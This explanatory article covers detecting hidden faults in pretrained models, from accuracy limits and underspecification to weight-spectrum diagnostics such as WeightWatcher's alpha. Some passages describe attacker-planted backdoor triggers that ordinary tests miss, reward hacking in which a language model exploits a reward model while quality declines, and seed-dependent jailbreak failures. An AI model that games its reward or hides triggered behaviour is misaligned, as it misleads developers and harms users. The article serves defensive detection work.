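# Detecting hidden problems in pretrained models that training and test accuracy do not reveal

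## What do accuracy figures measure, and what is a weight matrix?

A pretrained model is a neural network that someone else has trained. Its user receives it as a finished set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Users mostly judge such a model by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on examples it did not see in training. Test accuracy can be high even when some layers have trained badly or an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour in the network. Researchers in several lines of work therefore look for signs of such problems in the weights themselves, often without running the network on any data.

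The typical user downloads the model from a public site. The largest is Hugging Face, which had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A repository normally holds the weight files and a model card, where the developer explains what the model does and may state its accuracy. The training data are usually missing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports a count by Pepe and colleagues, who examined 159,000 Hugging Face models and found that 14% disclosed their training datasets. Disclosure is more common among popular models, but it is declining. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It also describes a growing number of intermediaries who adapt or compress other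 developers' models and publish the result, so an accuracy figure on a model card may belong to an earlier version of the weights.

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) starts from the position of a user who has neither the training data nor the test data, and who may not know how the developer set up the training. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) adds that anyone who builds on an open model has to assume that its training left no significant defects, and that testing a large model is expensive.

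### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

For a network that sorts photographs into classes, training accuracy is the share of training photographs it labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for photographs that the developer held out of training, usually from the same source. Researchers often quote the error instead, which is the share of wrong answers.

Users want to know how well a model will generalise, meaning how well it will do on new examples. The exact measure would be its average error over an endless stream of new examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that nobody can compute this, so developers estimate it from a finite test set. The estimate is fairly tight when the test set is large. For a model that scores 90% on 10,000 independently drawn photographs, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. But the estimate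 holds only for new examples that resemble the test examples. If the user's photographs come from a different camera or country, the figure may no longer apply.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, usually measured as training accuracy minus test accuracy. A model with 99% training accuracy and 91% test accuracy has a gap of 8 percentage points. Overfitting widens the gap because the model learns both the underlying pattern and accidents of its training examples. *Generalization*, a set of Boston University course notes, shows this with ten noisy points from a sine curve. A degree-9 polynomial passes through all ten points, so it has zero training error, but it swings wildly between them. A cubic does best on new points from the same curve.

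Neural networks can overfit far more drastically. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced its labels with random ones, so that there was no rule left to learn. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points. The networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy stayed near the 10% expected by chance. As training went on, their predictions on unseen photographs became more confident and differed more from one network to another. High training accuracy alone is therefore almost no guide to performance on new data. A perfect training score is not evidence of a fault either, because many networks that fit their training data almost perfectly still generalise well.

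Test accuracy is a better guide than training accuracy, provided that the developer did not use the test set to choose the model. A careful developer chooses the model using a separate validation set and uses the test set only once. The Boston University notes simulate an analyst who scores up to 50 variants of a model on the same six test points and reports the best result. After about five variants, the true error stops improving, but the reported error keeps falling. By twenty, it is lower than any real model could achieve given the noise in the data. Real test sets are much larger, so the effect is smaller, but a user who sees only the final figure cannot tell how many variants were scored on the test set. Even a test score free of this problem is an average over ordinary examples, so it can miss faults that those examples do not reveal.

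### Layers, weight matrices and weight differences

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph, and passes on another list. In the basic design it does so in three steps. It multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, adds a second list of numbers b (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function φ, which for example sets negative values to zero:

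output = φ(Wx + b)

A weight matrix is a table of numbers with one row for each output and one column for each input. Each output is a sum of all the inputs, weighted by the numbers in its row. Training gradually adjusts the network's weight matrices until its final outputs match the training labels. The matrices then stay fixed, so anyone with the model file can study them without any data.

Real networks contain many such matrices. In a Transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has four weight matrices in its attention module, which combines information from different positions in the text, and two more in the module that follows. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a single attention matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture.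 Martin and colleagues split the weights of these layers into several ordinary matrices and analyse each one.

Few users train a model from scratch. They fine-tune, which means that they continue the training of an existing base model on a smaller dataset for their own task. If W₀ is a weight matrix of the base model and W the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W₀

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so ΔW is as large as the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reduced the number of trained weights by freezing W₀ and writing the difference as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. With r = 4, the two thin matrices for one GPT-3 attention matrix hold 98,304 numbers in total, instead of 151 million. Adapting two of the four attention matrices in each layer this way shrank the file stored for each task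 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Such a file is a LoRA adapter. The user multiplies BA by a fixed scaling constant and adds the result to the base weights, which gives a merged matrix with the same dimensions as the original. An inspector who has the adapter already has the weight difference, but one who has only the merged model must first find the right base model and subtract its weights. Even a small adapter can cause unintended harm. Martin and Hinrichs warn that a developer who fine-tunes a large model on a small dataset may unwittingly overfit it and make it worse at its intended use.

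### Singular values, eigenvalues and norms

A table of 151 million numbers is too large to read, so researchers reduce it to quantities that describe what the matrix does to its inputs. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere turns the input (x, y) into (3x, y). If the inputs run around a circle of radius 1, the outputs trace an ellipse that reaches 3 units from the centre along the x-axis and 1 unit along the y-axis. These two lengths are the singular values of the matrix.

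Every weight matrix amounts to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. Its singular values are the amounts of stretch along those axes. A real layer has thousands of these axes, each a mixture of many inputs.

Square matrices have eigenvalues, which are related to singular values. A number λ is an eigenvalue if multiplying some non-zero vector by the matrix gives λ times that vector. Many weight matrices are not square, so researchers first multiply the transpose Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns exchanged) by W, which always gives a square matrix. For the 3-and-1 matrix, the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 9 and 1, the numbers on its diagonal. For any W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of the singular values of W. Martin and colleagues call WᵀW the layer's correlation matrix. In some formulas they also divide it by N, the longer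 side of W, which here would change the eigenvalues to 4.5 and 0.5 but keep their ratio the same. The full set of these eigenvalues is the layer's spectrum, and the diagnostics that fit a power law to a layer start from the spectrum's histogram.

Three further numbers summarise the whole matrix:

| Quantity | How to compute it | Value for the 3-and-1 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | Largest singular value | 3 |
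| Squared Frobenius norm | Sum of the squares of all entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Stable rank | Squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm | 10/9, or about 1.11 |

The spectral norm measures scale, as the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. The stable rank measures roughly how many directions the matrix uses. The ordinary rank counts every non-zero singular value, however small, so a tiny change to the matrix can change its rank. For example, a matrix with 3 and 0 on its diagonal has rank 1. Changing the 0 to 0.001 raises the rank to 2, although the matrix does almost the same thing as before, while the stable rank rises only from 1 to about 1.0000001. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, note that the stable rank always lies between 1 and the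 ordinary rank. It equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal, so a matrix with 3 and 3 on its diagonal has a stable rank of exactly 2. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the spectral norm ten times larger but does not change the stable rank.

A large singular value means that the layer strongly amplifies one direction of its input. The 3-and-1 matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), so an input with equal coordinates comes out pointing mostly along the first. Signals in strongly amplified directions are also less obscured by noise. Suppose that random noise of unit variance disturbs each coordinate of an input of length 1. Ipsen and Saibaba give a formula for the expected squared noise in the product Wx, relative to the squared signal. For this matrix, the ratio is 10/9 if the input points along the first coordinate and 10 if it points along the second. The stable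 rank is the lowest value that this ratio can take. A large singular value is not in itself a fault. The amplified direction may carry the network's most useful learned feature or an attacker's trigger, and we cannot tell which from the size of the value.

### How to score a detector

Most fault-detection methods give each model a score, and the user flags every model whose score exceeds a threshold. Researchers evaluate these detectors on models they already know to be faulty or sound. The true-positive rate is the share of faulty models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound models that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

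Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches two backdoored models and wrongly flags one clean model. At 0.35, it catches all three backdoored models, still with one false alarm. At 0.75, it raises no false alarms but misses one backdoored model.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains it more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The six models above form nine such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

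A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because most test collections contain about as many faulty models as sound ones, while faulty models are probably rarer in practice. If 100 of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

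### The faults in question

Some faults arise during training, such as when a layer learns very little because there is too little data. Others arise later, when a developer compresses the model. Storing each weight with fewer bits, or training a small model to imitate a large one, can damage some layers more than others. A model can also lose a generalisation it once had if training continues long after its test accuracy has peaked.

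Memorised records are mainly a privacy risk, since an outsider may be able to work out that a certain person's data were in the training set. The generalisation gap is a poor way to find them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that the gap is an average and cannot identify individual memorised examples, and that memorising rare examples can even improve performance on new data. Backdoors are usually planted deliberately by an attacker, who trains the model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. A network may also have learned the wrong rule. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them will still score well if the cows in the test photographs are standing in fields.

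## Why can a model score well and still be faulty?

The cow classifier keeps its high score because its test photographs have the same flaw as its training photographs. Other faults can go unnoticed because they occur too rarely to affect the average or because they involve properties that accuracy does not measure. The reason a fault goes unnoticed determines whether a better test would find it.

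### Failures that are too rare to affect an average

Suppose a network gives a badly wrong answer on 1 input in 100,000, and its developer tests it on 10,000 independently drawn examples. The test has only about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of including even one such failure. If one does appear, it lowers the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the test's standard error. In a network with 90% accuracy, the failure would also be mixed in with about 1,000 ordinary errors, and the developer would have no reason to pick it out.

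A larger test is more likely to reveal this fault, but the developer would need about 300,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that answers a million queries a day would run into it about ten times a day. Even if a test of 10,000 examples produces no failures of a certain type, a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

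This arithmetic holds only if the failure turns up at random in ordinary use. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, so a test set of normal sentences will almost never include the one the attacker chose, and adding more normal sentences barely helps.

A model can also fail often on a small group with little effect on its average accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) used a test set of about 4,000 clinical skin photographs. Only 109 showed type V skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by its tone and response to sunlight. If a network's accuracy on those 109 photographs dropped by 30 percentage points, its overall accuracy would drop by only 0.8 points.

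### Different networks with the same accuracy

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these random choices, so repeating the training with a different seed produces a different network. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. The equation x + y = 10 is a useful analogy. The pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) satisfy it equally well, but they differ in quantities the equation doesn't determine, such as x − y, which is 0 for the first pair and 8 for the second.

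To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ImageNet test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times and ran the same tests. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for corruptions at their highest intensity.

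| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies were about 20 times more spread out on pixelated ones. If the accuracies on pixelated photographs roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of the networks scored between 15% and 25%. Ordinary test accuracy would not have helped a user choose a better network, because its correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images was too weak to distinguish from zero. The networks differed much less on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet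 than on pixelated photographs.

The same paper reports similar experiments on medical images, with smaller samples. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random numbers used at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The performance of ten networks varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain the variation in three of the four types the researchers checked. The exception was type IV (p = 0.03), and one such result in four checks could easily be due to chance.

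Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four training durations, again changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best seeds exceeded 95%. To check whether those networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. After the longest training, the best quarter of the networks on one half did only 0.02% better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the true variance in accuracy, measured over unlimited similar photographs, is about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set, so most of the apparent difference between seeds was noise from the finite test set.

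This fits with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that their networks differed on ordinary ImageNet photographs by about as much as chance would produce, but differed more on ObjectNet. Jordan also says that seeds do produce networks of different quality when training is unstable or when the test data are distributed differently from the training data. A user can probably ignore the seed if their inputs closely resemble the training data, but not if the inputs come from a new camera.

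Some properties vary with the seed even when the inputs are familiar. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concerns certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the network's answer. For networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation between certified robustness on one test set and on a second was at least 96.6%. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, it was as low as 31.1%. Training many networks and keeping the most robust one may therefore work for one dataset but not another.

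Results for language models are also mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that performance and internal representations were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that small models with the same data and safety training failed on noticeably different adversarial prompts when their pretraining seeds differed. Together, these results suggest that models can have similar average performance but fail on very different inputs.

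### Test data that share a flaw with the training data

An underspecified procedure may return a good network or a bad one, but in other cases the data favour the bad one. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier, studied by Winkler and colleagues, that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, and the ink was visible in the photographs. The doctors may have used information that the photographs do not contain, so a network that uses the ink can score higher than one that uses only the lesion. Such a network would be of little use in a clinic, where doctors would not yet have marked the lesions.

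Suppose that half the lesions in a test set are cancerous, and that ink surrounds 90% of the cancerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A network that has learned only to detect ink would score 92.5%. On photographs without ink, it would call every lesion harmless and score 50%. Testing it on more photographs from the same hospital would give about the same score as before, 92.5%. Retraining with a new seed would not help much, because ink is the best predictor in these data. Researchers have also planted shortcuts in networks, including some for radiotherapy, to see whether an inspector can find them.

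The test set can also overlap with the training set. Suppose a language model would answer 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly without having been trained on any of them, but 20% of the questions, with their answers, were in its training data. If it has memorised all of those, it will score 76%. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that the usual training records don't distinguish this gain from a real improvement, because in both cases the loss (the error measure that training minimises) falls and the benchmark score rises. Detecting the overlap requires checking whether the model was trained on the questions, or testing it on questions written after the training data was collected.

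### Training errors that leave the usual measurements looking healthy

Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for when a system is failing but every measurement in use gives a value that a healthy system could also give. In language model training, those measurements are typically the loss, the reward and some benchmark scores. Benchmark overlap is one of four training-time cases in Bajaj's paper.

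Bajaj's most concrete case is a programming error in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that many researchers use to train language models by reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the model's weights are adjusted to increase the reward. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference model. TRL's version of one popular method, GRPO, corrected this penalty with a ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Bajaj's account, the ratio is the probability the current model gives the token divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Under one setting, the code replaced the individual ratios with their average over the whole answer. For a three-token answer with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it would have used 1 for every token, so the correction would have been wrong for the first and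 last.

The affected runs looked normal, with falling loss, rising reward and plausible benchmark scores. A contributor eventually found the error by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Nobody knows how many training runs it affected, and Bajaj does not estimate how much worse the resulting models were. The case therefore shows that such an error can go unnoticed, but not that it did serious damage.

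In the other cases, Bajaj applies the same idea to problems researchers already knew about, such as reward hacking. Developers often train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bajaj cites Gao and colleagues, who found that after a certain amount of this training, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers declines on a separate gold-standard measure. The developer's charts show the reward, so they show only improvement. Detecting the problem takes a separate evaluation by people, which Bajaj says developers often omit or run only on the final model.

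The remaining case is mode collapse, in which the model learns to give a narrow range of answers that reliably earn a high reward. Each answer looks good when a grader scores it alone, so the lack of variety becomes visible only when someone compares many answers. In a related example from Pandey's study of deployed systems, which Bajaj cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

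### Properties that accuracy does not measure

Even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not reveal, for example, whether a network has memorised training records, because a network that has memorised them can be exactly as accurate as one that has not.

Accuracy also does not show how well a model tolerates compression, because it depends only on which class scores highest, not on the margin. Suppose two networks correctly identify a photograph of a cat, one with scores of 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog, and the other with 0.95 and 0.05. If a developer then stores the weights with fewer bits and this shifts each score by 0.02, the first network may answer "dog", while the second will still answer "cat". Two networks with the same accuracy before compression can therefore differ considerably in accuracy afterwards.

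Accuracy also does not measure consistency. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. This matters most for automated work in which one wrong step spoils the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) introduces a test of consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated tries.

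The Google researchers tested 18 language models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the ability, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when the test required consistent success. The gap was larger in a wider group of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 98.5% to 100% with repeated tries allowed but 18.6% to 92.4% when consistency was required.

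These figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder than everyday use. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google has kept 432 of the 544 questions private to prevent future models from training on them.

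### Faults with a known test and faults without one

Humanity's First Exam is a better test, and it exposed a fault that single-try accuracy had concealed. Similar tests would reveal many of the other faults. D'Amour and colleagues use the term stress test for an evaluation that checks a specific requirement with inputs chosen for the purpose. One type compares accuracy between groups, such as skin types. Another uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera. A third type changes one detail of the input and compares the answers. For example, to check a language model for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, recommend that developers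 specify such tests for any system they intend to use in practice, and warn that developers will have to revise the tests as requirements and conditions change.

All of these tests depend on someone knowing what to look for. The eye-disease researchers knew that clinics use different cameras. A test for ink marks is easy to write once someone has thought of ink. For a backdoor, the tester would have to guess the trigger. Trying the trillion three-word phrases would take about 32 years at a thousand phrases a second, and the trigger might have four words or be a pattern in a picture. The tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour, which may be difficult if it is, for example, a subtle error in computer code.

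Bajaj similarly distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has set it up, from structural blindness, where no use of the available signals could reveal the failure. Bajaj puts the TRL error in the structural category, although the paper also lists an audit of the individual ratios as a way to detect it. The developer of an affected model could have run that audit, but someone who downloads the finished model cannot, because the ratios existed only during training. Benchmark overlap is also easier for a developer to detect, because a developer with the training data can search it for the test questions, while a user without the data has to rely on indirect evidence.

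Reading the weights is most useful when nobody knows what test to write or the user has no suitable test data, because the inspector doesn't need to guess the trigger or collect labelled photographs. But it only works if the fault leaves a recognisable mark in the weights, and not every fault will. For example, a network that has learned to detect ink instead of cancer may have layers just as well trained as those of a network that has learned to detect cancer.

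## How is a layer's spectrum turned into a diagnosis?

A badly trained layer may still have a spectrum like that of a table of random numbers, because training starts from random weights and a layer that has learned little should stay close to them. According to heavy-tailed self-regularisation (HT-SR), an empirical theory that Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney published in 2018, the spectra of well-trained layers develop a heavy tail, in which larger eigenvalues become rarer only slowly, roughly following a power law. Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher fits this power law to each layer's spectrum and reports its exponent, alpha. It needs the model's weights but no data.

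### From the weights to the spectrum

The spectrum comes from the layer's correlation matrix, here in the form that includes division by N, the longer side of the weight matrix W:

X = WᵀW / N

This matrix has M eigenvalues, where M is the length of the shorter side of W, so a layer of 4,096 by 1,000 weights has a spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues. In practice the software computes the singular values of W and squares them.

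Dividing by N makes layers of different sizes comparable. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the average eigenvalue of X is σ², whatever the values of N and M. Most networks start training with weights already scaled down for the size of the layer, so Martin and colleagues leave out the division when they analyse real models. Leaving it out doesn't change alpha, which depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, but it does change any measure that uses their absolute size.

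### The comparison with random numbers

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the spectrum that X would have if W were a very large table of independent random numbers. It depends only on the variance σ² and the aspect ratio Q = N/M. All the eigenvalues lie between a lower edge λ₋ and an upper edge λ₊:

λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

For variance 1 and Q = 4, the edges are (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. A square matrix with the same variance has a wider range, from 0 to 4, and a matrix with Q = 100 has a range of only 0.81 to 1.21. Between the edges, the density of eigenvalues is

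ρ(λ) = Q / (2πσ²) × √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

The edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but they are nearly exact for ordinary layers. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) estimates that chance moves the largest eigenvalue by at most about 0.02 in the layers it studied, which had at least 400 or so eigenvalues. In the example with Q = 4, chance could easily produce an eigenvalue of 2.26 but not one of 5.

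The inspector knows Q from the layer's shape but not σ², the variance of the layer's random part, because what the layer has learned also adds to the total variance. The inspector therefore usually adjusts σ² until the curve fits the bulk, the main body of the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney made some of these fits by eye. WeightWatcher can make the fit automatically and count the eigenvalues beyond the curve's upper edge.

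Two of the paper's examples show how different the results can be. The first is LeNet5, a small digit classifier from the 1990s, retrained to 99.25% test accuracy. One of its layers has 2,450 by 500 weights, and the random curve fits most of the layer's 500 eigenvalues very well, with an upper edge at about 3.5. A few eigenvalues lie just above the edge, and several more are scattered between about 5 and 25. The second is AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. One of its layers has 9,216 by 4,096 weights, with eigenvalues that reach about 30. The bulk of this spectrum fades gradually into the tail with no visible edge, and even the best-fitting random curve misses much of it.

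### The phases from random-like to rank collapse

Martin and Mahoney treat a trained weight matrix as the sum of a random matrix and a learned part. As the learned part grows, the spectrum passes through five phases. They call the scheme "5+1" phases because they add a sixth, rank collapse, for layers constrained too strongly.

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur curve fits the whole spectrum |
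| Bleeding-out | The curve fits, except for a small shelf of eigenvalues just above the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | The curve fits the bulk, and one or more eigenvalues lie far above it |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs as the bulk begins to trail off into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No random curve fits well, and a power law describes the spectrum better |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are at or near zero, and one or a few very large ones dominate |

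The LeNet5 layer is in the bulk+spikes phase, with some bleeding-out at the edge. The AlexNet layer is between bulk-decay and heavy-tailed. The Marchenko–Pastur soft rank, which is λ₊ divided by the largest eigenvalue, tracks the same progression. It is 1 for a random matrix, about 3.5/25 = 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer, and 0 by definition when no random curve fits.

A single network can go through all the main phases. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and changed only the batch size, the number of examples processed before each weight update. With batches of 250 or more, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer was random-like. It showed bleeding-out at a batch size of 100 and clear spikes at 32. With still smaller batches the bulk began to decay, and at a batch size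 of 2 the spectrum was consistent with a heavy tail. Test accuracy was generally higher with smaller batches. In the longer 2018 paper, they produced rank collapse by penalising large weights very heavily.

A layer with a random-like spectrum may still have learned something, but too weakly for it to stand out in the eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney note that a network with such layers can generalise to some extent. A heavy-tailed spectrum usually comes from correlations between weights of ordinary size, not from a few enormous weights. Shuffling the entries of the matrix destroys those correlations, so the spectrum should return to the random range. WeightWatcher reports any eigenvalue that stays far above that range after shuffling as a correlation trap.

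### How the tool fits alpha

The names of the phases are descriptions of a picture. To compare thousands of layers, WeightWatcher summarises the tail of each spectrum as a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for eigenvalues between λmin and λmax

Here λmin is the point where the tail starts, and λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Each time λ doubles, the density of eigenvalues falls by a factor of 4 if alpha is 2, and by a factor of 16 if alpha is 4. If the power law continued without an upper limit, a tenth of the tail would lie beyond 10 times λmin for an alpha of 2, and a thousandth for an alpha of 4. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the tail is a straight line with slope −α.

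Alpha is a maximum-likelihood estimate, which means the value that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For a tail without an upper limit, the probability density at λ is

(α − 1)/λmin × (λ/λmin)^(−α)

Multiplying this density over the n eigenvalues in the tail and taking the logarithm gives n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin), plus a term that does not contain alpha. Its derivative with respect to alpha is zero when

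α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin)

Suppose the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, with λmin = 1. The natural logarithms of each eigenvalue's ratio to λmin are 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which add up to 4.159. Alpha is therefore 1 + 4/4.159, or about 1.96. Multiplying all four eigenvalues by ten would leave the ratios and alpha unchanged.

If the tail starts at 2 instead, the three remaining eigenvalues have ratios of 1, 2 and 4, and alpha is 1 + 3/2.079, or about 2.44. If it starts at 4, alpha is about 3.89. The usual warning threshold for overfitting is an alpha of 2, so moving the start of the tail from 1 to 2 moves this layer across that threshold even though its weights have not changed.

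The software tries many starting points for the tail. For each one, it fits alpha and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D, which is the largest gap between the share of tail eigenvalues below a given value and the share that the fitted power law predicts. It keeps the starting point with the smallest D. In the example, D is 1/4 for a tail starting at 1, 1/3 for a tail starting at 2 and 1/2 for a tail starting at 4, so the software selects 1 and reports an alpha of 1.96.

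With so few points, though, D measures little more than the number of eigenvalues in the tail. Real fits need far more points, and the WeightWatcher documentation sets a minimum of 50 eigenvalues per layer, only some of which are in the tail. That minimum rules out the last layer of many small classifiers. A network that sorts digits into ten classes has at most ten eigenvalues in its final layer, which is why Martin and Mahoney skipped that layer of LeNet5.

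Even with 50 eigenvalues in the tail, the estimate of alpha is quite uncertain. If the tail's starting point is fixed, the standard error of alpha is roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. An alpha of 5.5 from 50 eigenvalues has a standard error of about 0.6, and an alpha of 2 from 200 has one of about 0.07. These figures are rough because the formula treats the eigenvalues as independent, which they are not. They also leave out the uncertainty about where the tail starts. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) says that the fit is very sensitive to the starting point, and that starting too far out makes alpha too large, as in the example.

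Implementations can also differ, so two papers may report different values of alpha for the same layer. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called the Hill estimator, which does not count the eigenvalue at the threshold. With a threshold of 1, it gives 1 + 3/4.159, or about 1.72, for the same four eigenvalues. Leaving out that eigenvalue makes a negligible difference when the tail contains hundreds of them. The choice of tail can make a larger difference, because the user of the Hill estimator sets the tail's size, whereas WeightWatcher searches for the best starting point.

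### What the values of alpha mean

Alpha is usually read in three ranges. A value above about 6 suggests that the layer is undertrained, because its spectrum is still close to random. Values between about 2 and 6 are normal, and smaller values within this range are better according to HT-SR. A value below 2 suggests that the layer has overfitted its training data. Prakash and Martin call 2 the ideal value and treat it as a firm boundary, based on SETOL theory.

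Sources agree much less on the upper limit for alpha. Slides from Calculation Consulting, Martin's company, give 2 to 6 as the range for well-trained layers, whereas Martin and colleagues expect 2 to 4 and worry about values well above 6. Prakash and Martin put the limit at "5–6" in their general description, but elsewhere in the same paper they call layers well trained at 4 or below and underfitted at 5 or above. A layer with an alpha of 5.5 would fall within the slides' range for well-trained layers but count as underfitted under the cutoff of 5.

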